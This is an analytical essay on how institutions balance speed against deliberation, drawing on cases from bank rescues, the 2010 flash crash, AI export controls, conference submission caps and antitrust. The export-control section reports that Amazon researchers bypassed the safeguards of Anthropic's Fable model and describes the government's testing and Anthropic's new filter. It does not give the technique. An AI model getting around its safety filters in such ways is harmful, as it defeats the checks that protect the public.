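Parliaments can also move quickly when they choose to. Britain's government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law on 25 March. The Act limited most of its temporary powers to two years and required a House of Commons vote on them every six months. Enow's *The 30-Day problem*, an Oxford student's essay on whether democracies can keep up with AI, proposes a more general arrangement in which elected representatives set broad limits, let standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, and audit the results. She argues that societies do not have to choose between speed and democracy.

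Scheuerman could answer that delegating to experts is the shift he describes. Whether delegation weakens a legislature depends on whether the legislature can take the power back and whether its members check how officials use it. In September 2001, the US Congress took three days to authorise force against those responsible for the attacks on New York and Washington. The law had no end date, and presidents were still relying on it two decades later to use force against groups that did not exist in 2001. The British law also passed quickly but, unlike the American one, it forced legislators to return to the subject.

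### A weekend to answer a bank run

By the end of Thursday, March 9, 2023, customers had withdrawn $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, equal to a fifth of its assets at the end of 2022 (Good Morning America, 2023). California's regulator closed the bank on Friday. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 that federal insurance covers, so thousands of companies did not know whether they could pay their staff. Regulators had to respond by Monday morning, when worried customers could start withdrawing their money from other banks.

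The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, normally has to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, which can leave large depositors with losses. Congress created an exception in 1991 for failures that threaten the whole financial system. According to an FDIC memorandum, two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's must recommend the exception in writing, and the Treasury secretary then decides after consulting the president.

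Over the weekend, the two regulators gathered information from market participants and companies and set out six grounds for using the exception, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FDIC's board met at 5:03 p.m. on Sunday. The meeting runs from page 3 to page 15 of the transcript (FDIC, 2023), and the pages are short, so the directors probably talked for about a quarter of an hour. They approved the recommendation unanimously and sent [their written reasons](#) to the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, that day.

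The agenda also covered two other failing banks, Signature and First Republic, though First Republic stayed open for another seven weeks. An update on Silicon Valley Bank was not ready for a decision, and the FDIC left it for a later written vote, according to its minutes.

The directors met for only a quarter of an hour, but they had the weekend to discuss the matter beforehand, and Congress had debated the least-cost requirement 32 years earlier. The regulators set that requirement aside, as the law allowed, without consulting the public, Congress, or the other banks that would have to refill the insurance fund.

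GAO reviewed the decision later, concluding in January 2025 that it had probably helped to prevent further instability, since most financial conditions appeared to have stabilised by the end of March 2023. It added that nobody knows how markets would have behaved without the exception, and that protecting every deposit may encourage banks and depositors to take more risks. The FDIC estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion of losses that uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). A law passed since then requires a failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on how it supervised the bank.

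In bank supervision, the slowness was mere delay. Reg Report (2024), citing an earlier GAO review, says regulators had identified numerous concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature as early as 2018 but took no enforcement action. The review partly blamed the Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a minor concern to a formal action. Supervisors had plenty of information from five years of notes and warnings, and acting on it sooner might have spared them the weekend emergency.

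### Eighteen days of export controls on two AI models

In June 2026, the US government acted about as fast on a matter for which it had no such procedure. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced AI models before release, which gave officials 60 days to work out which models it covered. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that this work was almost certainly unfinished ten days later.

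On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. The timeline below draws on *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

| When (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | On a call about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials that his researchers have bypassed Fable's safeguards; he then tells the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent |
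| Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from both models without a licence |
| About 10 p.m. | Anthropic, which can't check its users' nationality, has switched both models off for everyone |
| Tuesday 16 June | Talks in Washington end without agreement |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
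| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Before they acted, senior officials received calls from at least five companies besides Amazon on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that Bessent, the national cyber director and the White House chief of staff held an emergency meeting. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release.

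The two sides disagree about how much officials consulted Anthropic. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes and would not explain the threat. Another source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times in advance and heard no objection.

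The Commerce Department skipped public comment by using an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company. It has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, yet covered foreign nationals from every country. It also questions whether sending a prompt to a model on an American server counts as exporting the model.

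Testing came only after the order. Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tried, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic benefits from that finding. The company also says that government researchers tested its old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The review led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

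Waiting a day could therefore have been useful, because officials could have identified what they still needed to learn, which was whether other public models could do the same thing. If they could, withdrawing Fable would protect nobody, and running one set of requests on eight models takes only hours. The argument for acting first is that a serious bypass would have exposed banks and power grids for as long as the model stayed online. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. That argument supports a short suspension while someone checks, but the checking and negotiation took 18 days.

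No court has filled the gap. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to a page from its lawyers, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finished its voluntary testing framework in early August but did not publish it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

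| | Silicon Valley Bank | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted | Two boards, the Treasury, the president, market participants | Senior officials, Amazon and other companies; Anthropic, to a disputed extent |
| Skipped | The least-cost rule, public comment, a vote in Congress | Public comment, a published test of the claim, a vote in Congress |
| Reasons given | Six written grounds | A confidential letter that, Anthropic says, gave no details of the concern |
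| Reviewed afterwards | GAO reports to Congress | Joint testing by the government and the company; a lawsuit that ended without a ruling |

The bank regulators had roughly twice as long, but the larger difference is that Congress had already decided who had to agree and what they had to put in writing.

### What hourly readings would do to representation

Legislators respond to information about what their constituents want. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested this during a 2008 special session in New Mexico. They surveyed more than 10,000 residents about a proposal to spend part of a budget surplus, then sent district results to a randomly chosen half of the 70 members of the state's House of Representatives. Members who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinion than members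 who did not.

The experiment suggests that some legislators vote against their constituents because they don't know what those constituents think. It doesn't show that more frequent polling would be better, because each member in New Mexico got only one poll result, on one bill, shortly before the vote. Each result was based on roughly 150 people in the district and had a margin of error of about eight points.

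Suppose a legislator instead gets a fresh poll of 400 constituents every hour, and support for a bill is steady at 52%. By chance alone, about one poll in five will show less than half in favour. Over a ten-hour day, the chance of at least one such result is nearly 90%. A legislator who follows the latest figure would then change sides even though no constituent had changed their mind.

Hourly readings of public opinion would also make it harder to bargain. If a legislator promises her vote in return for money for rural clinics, the other side has to believe that she will keep her promise even if the 4 p.m. figures turn against it. The readings would mostly capture what people think before they have heard the arguments. A silicon sample, in which a language model simulates survey respondents, would be cheaper, but it would add the model's errors without asking any real people.

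To keep the benefit that Butler and Nickerson found, a legislature could commission two proper surveys on each major bill, one before the debate and one shortly before the vote. If opinion moves between them, members learn something about the effect of the arguments. Members can still vote against the second result, and they will have had time to prepare their reasons.

### Using AI to help people deliberate

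AI might also make deliberation itself quicker. Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran the best-known test, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statements with the highest predicted rankings, members criticised the winner, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

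The software did modestly better than human mediators, but it can run a thousand groups at once. The process collected objections well, since every member could criticise the draft in private. It was weaker at bringing in information held by others, because members never spoke to each other and the software didn't check facts. Members also had no binding decision to make, so the experiments could not show whether people on the losing side of a real law would accept it more readily.

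Public bodies have since used AI mainly to summarise what people write. Weinberg describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. He says this would previously have been impossible for a city government, but one person could read them all in about eight weeks at five minutes each, though this would be expensive. With an AI summary, staff could instead spend a week reading 400 of the originals to check it.

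A random check like that can still miss the most important concerns. In one of Weinberg's illustrations, 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them worry about one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary may fold those 200 comments into "community impact" or drop them. If an official reads 100 comments at random, she has a 13% chance of seeing none of the 200. On average she will see two, which she could easily dismiss as odd. She would do better to read 50 comments from each neighbourhood and then check whether the summary includes the concerns they raise.

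Weinberg thinks AI tools for public deliberation are ready to use, but that public institutions aren't ready to use them. Most parliaments and councils lack staff who can judge the software, so they write loose specifications that vendors interpret liberally. They also routinely waive their audit rights or exercise them badly, and no international standard exists for these tools. He wants public bodies to hire people with the right skills, show participants how the software classified their comments, and reject any tool that loses minority views more often than human summarisers do. These conditions are sensible, but he also describes public-sector pay and hiring as poorly suited to attracting the staff needed.

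He doubts that better design can remove the conflict between speed and reflection. A government could put 50,000 responses through software in 48 hours, but nobody would have had time to understand why people disagree. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, propose slowing the software down with "meaningful frictions", which interrupt participants and invite them to question its output. They tried this in workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin in 2024. The four workshops can show that people will put up with the interruptions, but showing that interrupted groups reach better conclusions would require comparing them with uninterrupted ones.

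### Comparing the safeguards

When an executive has to act before anyone can deliberate properly, rules can still protect some of what deliberation supplies.

| Safeguard | Where it works best | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers that expire | Orders that officials can undo | Legislators renew them by habit |
| A mandatory later vote | Powers that officials use for months | Members must accept or reject everything together |
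| A standing subcommittee | Secret or technical matters that need an answer tonight | Members grow too close to the officials they check |
| A cooling-off period | Lasting decisions that can wait | The crisis or the rival doesn't wait |
| Limits set in advance | Decisions of a familiar kind | Something happens that nobody foresaw |

Expiry works because it changes what happens when legislators do nothing. Under the US National Emergencies Act, a president can renew an emergency every year without asking Congress. Congress can pass a resolution to end it, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. Congress first passed such a resolution in 2019, and President Trump vetoed it. If emergencies instead lapsed after 30 days unless both chambers approved them, 218 representatives could end one by voting no.

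Later votes can become a formality. In September 2020, the House of Commons voted by 330 to 24 to keep the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers. The debate was short, and members had to keep or drop all the powers together. The vote also did not affect most lockdown rules, because ministers had imposed them under an older public health law. An expiry date therefore needs to cover the action itself, whichever law the executive used.

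Neither an expiry date nor a later vote could have undone the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, because they could withdraw their money on Monday morning. For decisions like that, safeguards have to apply before the decision is made, as the two-thirds votes and the written grounds did. Officials could, by contrast, lift the export controls on any day. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new agency for such cases. The agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours, could then order a temporary remedy, and would have to publish a written finding within 30 days or let the order lapse.

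The 30-day limit alone would not have helped Anthropic's customers, because the actual controls lasted 18 days. The 72-hour check might have helped, since Rasser wants the remedy to match the finding, with a patch and monitoring for a narrow bypass and an emergency order only for an acute threat. But the government would need enough staff to meet the deadline. Its existing testing centre has about 30, and if two companies' models came under suspicion in the same week, the centre might have to approve an order it had not properly checked.

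A standing subcommittee can give an answer the same night if its members are on call. Its small size helps only a little. Suppose each director of a nine-person board has a 40% chance of answering the phone at 11 p.m. The chance of reaching a majority of five is 27%, and the chance of reaching two members of a three-person subcommittee is 35%. If the three are on call and each answers 95% of the time, the chance rises to 99%. The subcommittee should also report to the full board the next morning, or the other six directors will gradually lose track of what the company is doing.

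Cooling-off periods suit decisions that are meant to last. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so voters can replace the members before the second vote. A company could require two board meetings a week apart before it sells a division or signs a ten-year contract.

The retailer's board could have prepared for the midnight offer by setting limits in advance. The chief executive might commit up to £1 million alone and up to £3 million with two members of the subcommittee, while anything larger waits for the full board. The £6 million lease would need the full board, so she could tell the seller this at 6 p.m. and ask for an extension until noon. If the seller refuses, the retailer may lose a good warehouse, which would cost it £1 million by the agents' valuation, compared with the £6 million it could lose on a building about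 to be demolished.

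## Agreeing to slow down, by rule or between rivals

The retailer's board can take until noon to decide only if the seller agrees to wait. A rule that slowed every competitor at once would give them all time to think, but each would still have a reason to break it.

Suppose two retailers each earn £100,000 a month while their staff set prices in the daytime. Repricing around the clock costs £8,000 a month in software and on-call pay and takes £20,000 of profit from a rival that doesn't do it.

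| | Second retailer stays slow | Second retailer speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| First retailer stays slow | Each earns £100,000 | First earns £80,000, second £112,000 |
| First retailer speeds up | First earns £112,000, second £80,000 | Each earns £92,000 |

The two retailers are in what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns £12,000 more by speeding up, whatever the other does, so both speed up and each ends up £8,000 worse off than if neither had.

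The dilemma disappears if speed costs more than it brings in. If hasty repricing also causes £15,000 of mistakes a month, a retailer that speeds up alone earns £97,000, and one that follows a fast rival earns £77,000 instead of £80,000. Both retailers then stay slow without an agreement. The same happens if few customers compare prices, so that speed brings in only £5,000. A company should therefore check that speed is profitable before looking for a way to end the race.

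Where speed does pay, an agreement to stay slow is only as reliable as the rivals' ability to detect cheating. A retailer that secretly speeds up gains £12,000 a month until its rival notices. After that both race, and the cheat earns £8,000 a month less than under the agreement. If the rival notices within a month, six weeks of racing cancel the gain. If the rival takes six months to notice, the cheat has gained £72,000, which takes nine months of racing to cancel.

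### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial traders competed on speed long before AI agents existed, and exchanges and regulators have tried several ways to slow the race. They learned most from an afternoon in 2010 when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The timeline combines the regulators' account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, with figures from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

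| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's software starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini's price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders have shrunk to under 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
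| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:40–3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The fund's software paced its sales by volume alone, selling 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute at any price. High volume usually means many willing buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth, and the software responded by selling more. If volume rises from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, such a program increases its sales from 1,800 to 5,400 a minute, even if nobody new wants to buy.

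Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders followed prices the same way during the crash as on the three days before. Together with slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far fewer than the fund was trying to sell. The crash therefore did not require a malfunction or panic among the fast traders. A price limit in the fund's instructions would have stopped the selling early.

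### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts activity automatically when a measured limit is crossed. The one that paused the E-mini was set to trigger if waiting orders would move the price more than six index points, or roughly half a percent, at once. During the five-second pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does every morning.

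The five-second pause was too short for a committee to meet but long enough for buyers to place orders. The E-mini then recovered, though one case can't prove that the pause was the cause. Many individual shares, which had no such pause, kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, so a halt in one market may do little for the markets connected to it.

US exchanges now also block trades in a share at prices outside a band around its average over the previous five minutes. The band is 5, 10 or 20% either way for most shares, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*. A share with a 5% band that has averaged $50 can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. A separate rule stops the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020.

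The prospect of a halt can also cause the selling it is meant to stop. An investor who planned to sell at 3 p.m. may sell at noon if the index is down 6.5%, for fear of being locked in. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in theory that this can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely, which researchers call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with another model.

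In January 2016, China began halting share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. On 7 January, prices reached the second limit within minutes of the first halt ending, and regulators suspended the rule that night. This looked like a magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a limit stops them, but investors were also worried about China's currency, so prices might have fallen a long way regardless. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit starts a five-minute auction. People have less reason to rush to sell if they expect to be able to trade again so soon.

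A company that freezes refunds once its agents have paid out £10,000 in a day could create the same rush. If staff know about the limit, they may push doubtful refunds through in the morning. A short pause for review would give them less reason to do this.

### Making a microsecond worthless

Circuit breakers act only in emergencies, and the speed race continues the rest of the time. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the race on a basic rule that modern exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival.

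Suppose a trading firm is offering 1,000 shares at $100.00 when news makes them worth $100.10. The firm rushes to withdraw its offer while four equally fast rivals rush to accept it. The first to reach the exchange wins, so the firm has an 80% chance of losing $100. It covers that risk by charging ordinary investors slightly more on every trade. Each firm can improve its odds by buying faster equipment, but if they all do, the odds stay the same.

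Budish and colleagues propose holding auctions at regular intervals, such as every tenth of a second, and treating all orders within an interval as simultaneous. The firm then usually has time to withdraw its offer. If it doesn't, the four rivals have to outbid one another for the 1,000 shares, which pushes the price towards $100.10. Everyone in the auction trades at the same price, and arriving a microsecond sooner gives no advantage.

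The interval has to be long compared with the difference in speed. *Libra* (2019), a paper on a rival exchange design, calculates the slower trader's chance of winning as

½ × (interval − delay) / interval,

assuming that news comes at random times and that two orders in the same batch have equal chances. With a 2-millisecond interval, a trader who is one millisecond slower wins only 25% of the time. *Libra* treats this as a serious weakness, but at a tenth of a second the same trader wins 49.5% of the time.

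The formula can also be used to estimate how far apart deadlines must be for people to compete on nearly equal terms with AI agents. A manager who needs eight hours longer than a rival's agent has a 33% chance of winning a contested opportunity if deadlines are daily, and a 48% chance if they are weekly.

Batching may do less for stability than for fairness. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that batching would make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be waiting at each price. But in the model in *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015), auctions hardly steady prices unless they are about an hour apart, and traders would then set up other markets to use between auctions.

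### What happened when exchanges tried it

The best evidence comes from the opposite change. On 23 March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest shares with Korean ones. As Budish and colleagues' theory predicts, firms lost more to faster traders after the change, and investors' trading costs rose. The effect was concentrated in heavily traded shares, while other savings cancelled it out in less traded ones.

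Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports nearly the opposite, with more than twice as many shares on offer and a narrower gap between buying and selling prices. Citadel Securities is a market maker that profits from fast trading, but a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues also found benefits, according to Aldridge's *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and more accurately priced, though faster traders took more of the gains and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

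The samples explain part of the disagreement, since Indriawan and colleagues studied only the largest companies. The change also came at the start of the pandemic, which the Korean comparison can only partly correct for. Taiwan's five-second interval was 50 times as long as the tenth of a second in the original proposal, so news took longer to reach prices than it would under that proposal. The results are therefore weak evidence against very short batches.

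European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. According to Aldridge, the EU's markets regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions took their price from elsewhere. The auctions may protect some investors from faster traders, but they depend on prices set in continuous trading.

A speed bump delays orders without grouping them. The US exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds so that it can update the prices of some waiting orders before a fast trader can exploit the old prices. Exempting some orders from the delay can undermine this protection. In 2015 the Canadian exchange Alpha delayed most orders by one to three milliseconds but exempted certain offers to trade. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that this helped the firms making those offers but harmed trading conditions across the market.

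Major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions, as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes. Indriawan and colleagues suggest this is because exchanges earn their fees from trading volume, which rose in Taiwan after the switch from batch auctions to continuous trading. An exchange that batched alone would give up revenue to protect investors who could still trade elsewhere.

### Setting prices once a day

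Shops could batch their prices too. MacKay and Weinstein, in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, suggest that regulators in some markets should limit firms to setting prices once a day or once a week, all at the same moment. That would remove the speed advantage that lets a fast firm keep prices high. In Brown and MacKay's numerical example, it would lower the two firms' prices from 2.15 and 1.93 back to 1.00.

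Firms that compete on speed aren't always in a prisoner's dilemma, though. When a difference in speed raises both firms' profits, as in Brown and MacKay's model, customers bear the cost and neither firm is likely to ask for a timing rule.

Two governments have tried something similar with petrol prices. Since 2011, Austrian stations have been allowed to raise prices only at noon but can cut them at any time. In Western Australia, stations must tell the regulator by 2 p.m. what they will charge the next day, then keep that price for 24 hours from 6 a.m. MacKay and Weinstein cite one study that found prices fell in Austria and did not change significantly in Western Australia, and another that found margins rose substantially in Western Australia.

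Western Australia's rule is the closer test, because Austria's lets a fast station undercut its rivals all afternoon. Western Australia's unclear result is a reason for caution, because stations can use shared price data to coordinate, as Melbourne's retailers did.

A daily rule would be easy to enforce, since anyone can see when a price changes. MacKay and Weinstein also consider banning software that uses rivals' prices, but regulators would then have to inspect each company's program. The daily rule's main drawback is that it also blocks useful price changes. MacKay and Weinstein would let a supermarket mark down unsold sandwiches at 6 p.m. only if it had announced the markdown that morning. Such schedules can handle predictable changes in demand, but not a sudden heatwave.

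The rule would remove much of managers' night work. A rival couldn't cut the price of a coffee machine at 8 p.m., so nobody would need to be on call to respond.

### A limit of five papers

An overloaded institution can slow the flow of work it receives without needing its rivals to agree. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. AI tools then made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or many more without new rules.

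The STOC organisers limited each author to five papers, made submissions public and required authors' names. They also asked for a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author, not an AI, explains the work. In November 2026 the STOC website listed 1,665 papers, twice the earlier number and above the forecast range.

If each paper needs three readers, the 99 committee members would have about 50 papers each, compared with 24 before. The cap may have prevented an even larger increase, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. It limits how many papers each author can send, so the total can still grow if more people submit. If 100 new authors each send one paper, without coming near the limit, the committee has 100 more to read.

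The video requirement may slow submissions more effectively because it takes the author's own time. Someone who generates five papers in an afternoon still has to understand all five well enough to talk about them for about two hours in total. Missing the 16 November video deadline meant automatic withdrawal of the paper, so the final number may be lower than 1,665.

Submission limits can shut out people they weren't meant to stop. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, allows most authors 20 papers for 2027 but only one to those who have never published at a major conference in the field. That stops newcomers from flooding it with generated papers, but it also forces a doctoral student with two good first papers to choose between them. STOC lets authors ask for an exception, which is fairer as long as few do. A ministry that limits how many comments each person may submit on a bill would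 face the same problem and also have to tell real people from AI personas.

### What rival AI companies have agreed on

Competition among AI companies speeds up competition elsewhere, and the companies' cooperation so far has hardly slowed their own race. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety problems, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported. In August 2026, they and more than 100 other companies called for "collective action" against AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

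The two companies went further in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods, restricting access to the findings and moving their own systems to newer, unaffected standards by mid-2027.

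The agreement slows the spread of dangerous knowledge but not the research. According to the statement, slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies also give up little under the agreement, because neither would win customers by publishing a way to break the internet's encryption. If one did publish, the other would know the same day. Cooperation is easiest under these conditions, so the statement is weak evidence that the two would agree to delay a profitable model.

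Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a plan for collective restraint, which Emre Kazim describes in SiliconANGLE's *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026). Independent evaluators would get the same access to AI companies as employees do, leading companies in democratic countries would adopt common safety standards, and governments would then seek international agreements, including with China. Kazim supports the inspections but doubts the rest. He argues that a company can admit inspectors without slowing down, but would have to give up revenue under collective restraint.

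Kazim compares this with the 1972 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each side checked on the other by satellite rather than relying on promises alone. Satellites that can photograph a missile silo can't show what a company is training in its data centre. Without inspectors, one side might cheat for months before anyone noticed, and it would gain the most during that time.

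### Competition law

An agreement to slow down may also be illegal. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law has a similar ban. If the two retailers agreed to stop repricing at night, they would risk prosecution even if their only aim was to let their managers sleep.

Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Authorities have also pursued agreements to hold back technology. The US Justice Department sued the large carmakers in 1969 for jointly delaying pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

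Those companies delayed something that would have protected the public, whereas AI companies would say they were delaying something dangerous. A court might accept the difference, but few companies would want to be the test case. AI companies can more safely share information about security flaws, let in the same inspectors, or each decide alone to wait. If they want to delay products together, they would do better to ask legislators for a rule or an exemption. They could also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object, though its answer wouldn't bind private parties who might sue.

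### Who has to agree, and who loses

| Option | Who must agree | How a breach shows | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | The exchange or its regulator | Software blocks the trade | People who urgently need to sell |
| Batch auctions | In practice, all the main exchanges | The exchange's order records | Fast traders, and exchanges paid by volume |
| Daily price setting | Legislators or a regulator | Anyone can see a price change | Fast sellers, and shoppers who miss a markdown |
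| Cap on submissions | The institution alone | Authors' names, if they are genuine | Prolific authors, or newcomers if their cap is lower |
| Pact between AI companies | Every leading company, and probably governments | Inspectors inside the companies | Any company that keeps its word when others don't |

A common objection is that slowing down protects whoever is already ahead. An established retailer with loyal customers would probably welcome a rule that stopped a newcomer's agents from undercutting it overnight. MacKay and Weinstein answer that faster pricing software often just moves money from customers to sellers, so society loses little by discouraging it. That is true where prices have risen, but if a fast newcomer is cutting prices, the rule would protect the incumbent at customers' expense. Regulators should check which is happening before they impose the rule.

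Rivals outside the rule are harder to deal with. Suppose the law requires the two retailers to stay slow, and a foreign website that isn't bound by it takes £10,000 a month from each. Each retailer now earns £90,000. If racing would have kept the website out, each would have earned £92,000 by racing. In that case, the rule leaves them worse off once outsiders take more than £8,000 a month from each, which is the monthly cost of racing. The joint statement on cryptography raises the same concern, noting that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research.

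Institutions that everyone has to go through are less exposed to outsiders. An author who wants to speak at STOC has to follow its rules, and a supplier who wants to sell to a large retailer has to follow the retailer's. The retailer could announce that its buyers will compare all offers at noon on Tuesdays. Suppliers' agents would then gain nothing by sending offers at 3 a.m., and the buyers would have the morning to read them. The retailer would miss the occasional bargain that expires on a Monday, so it might let buyers accept small offers between Tuesdays.
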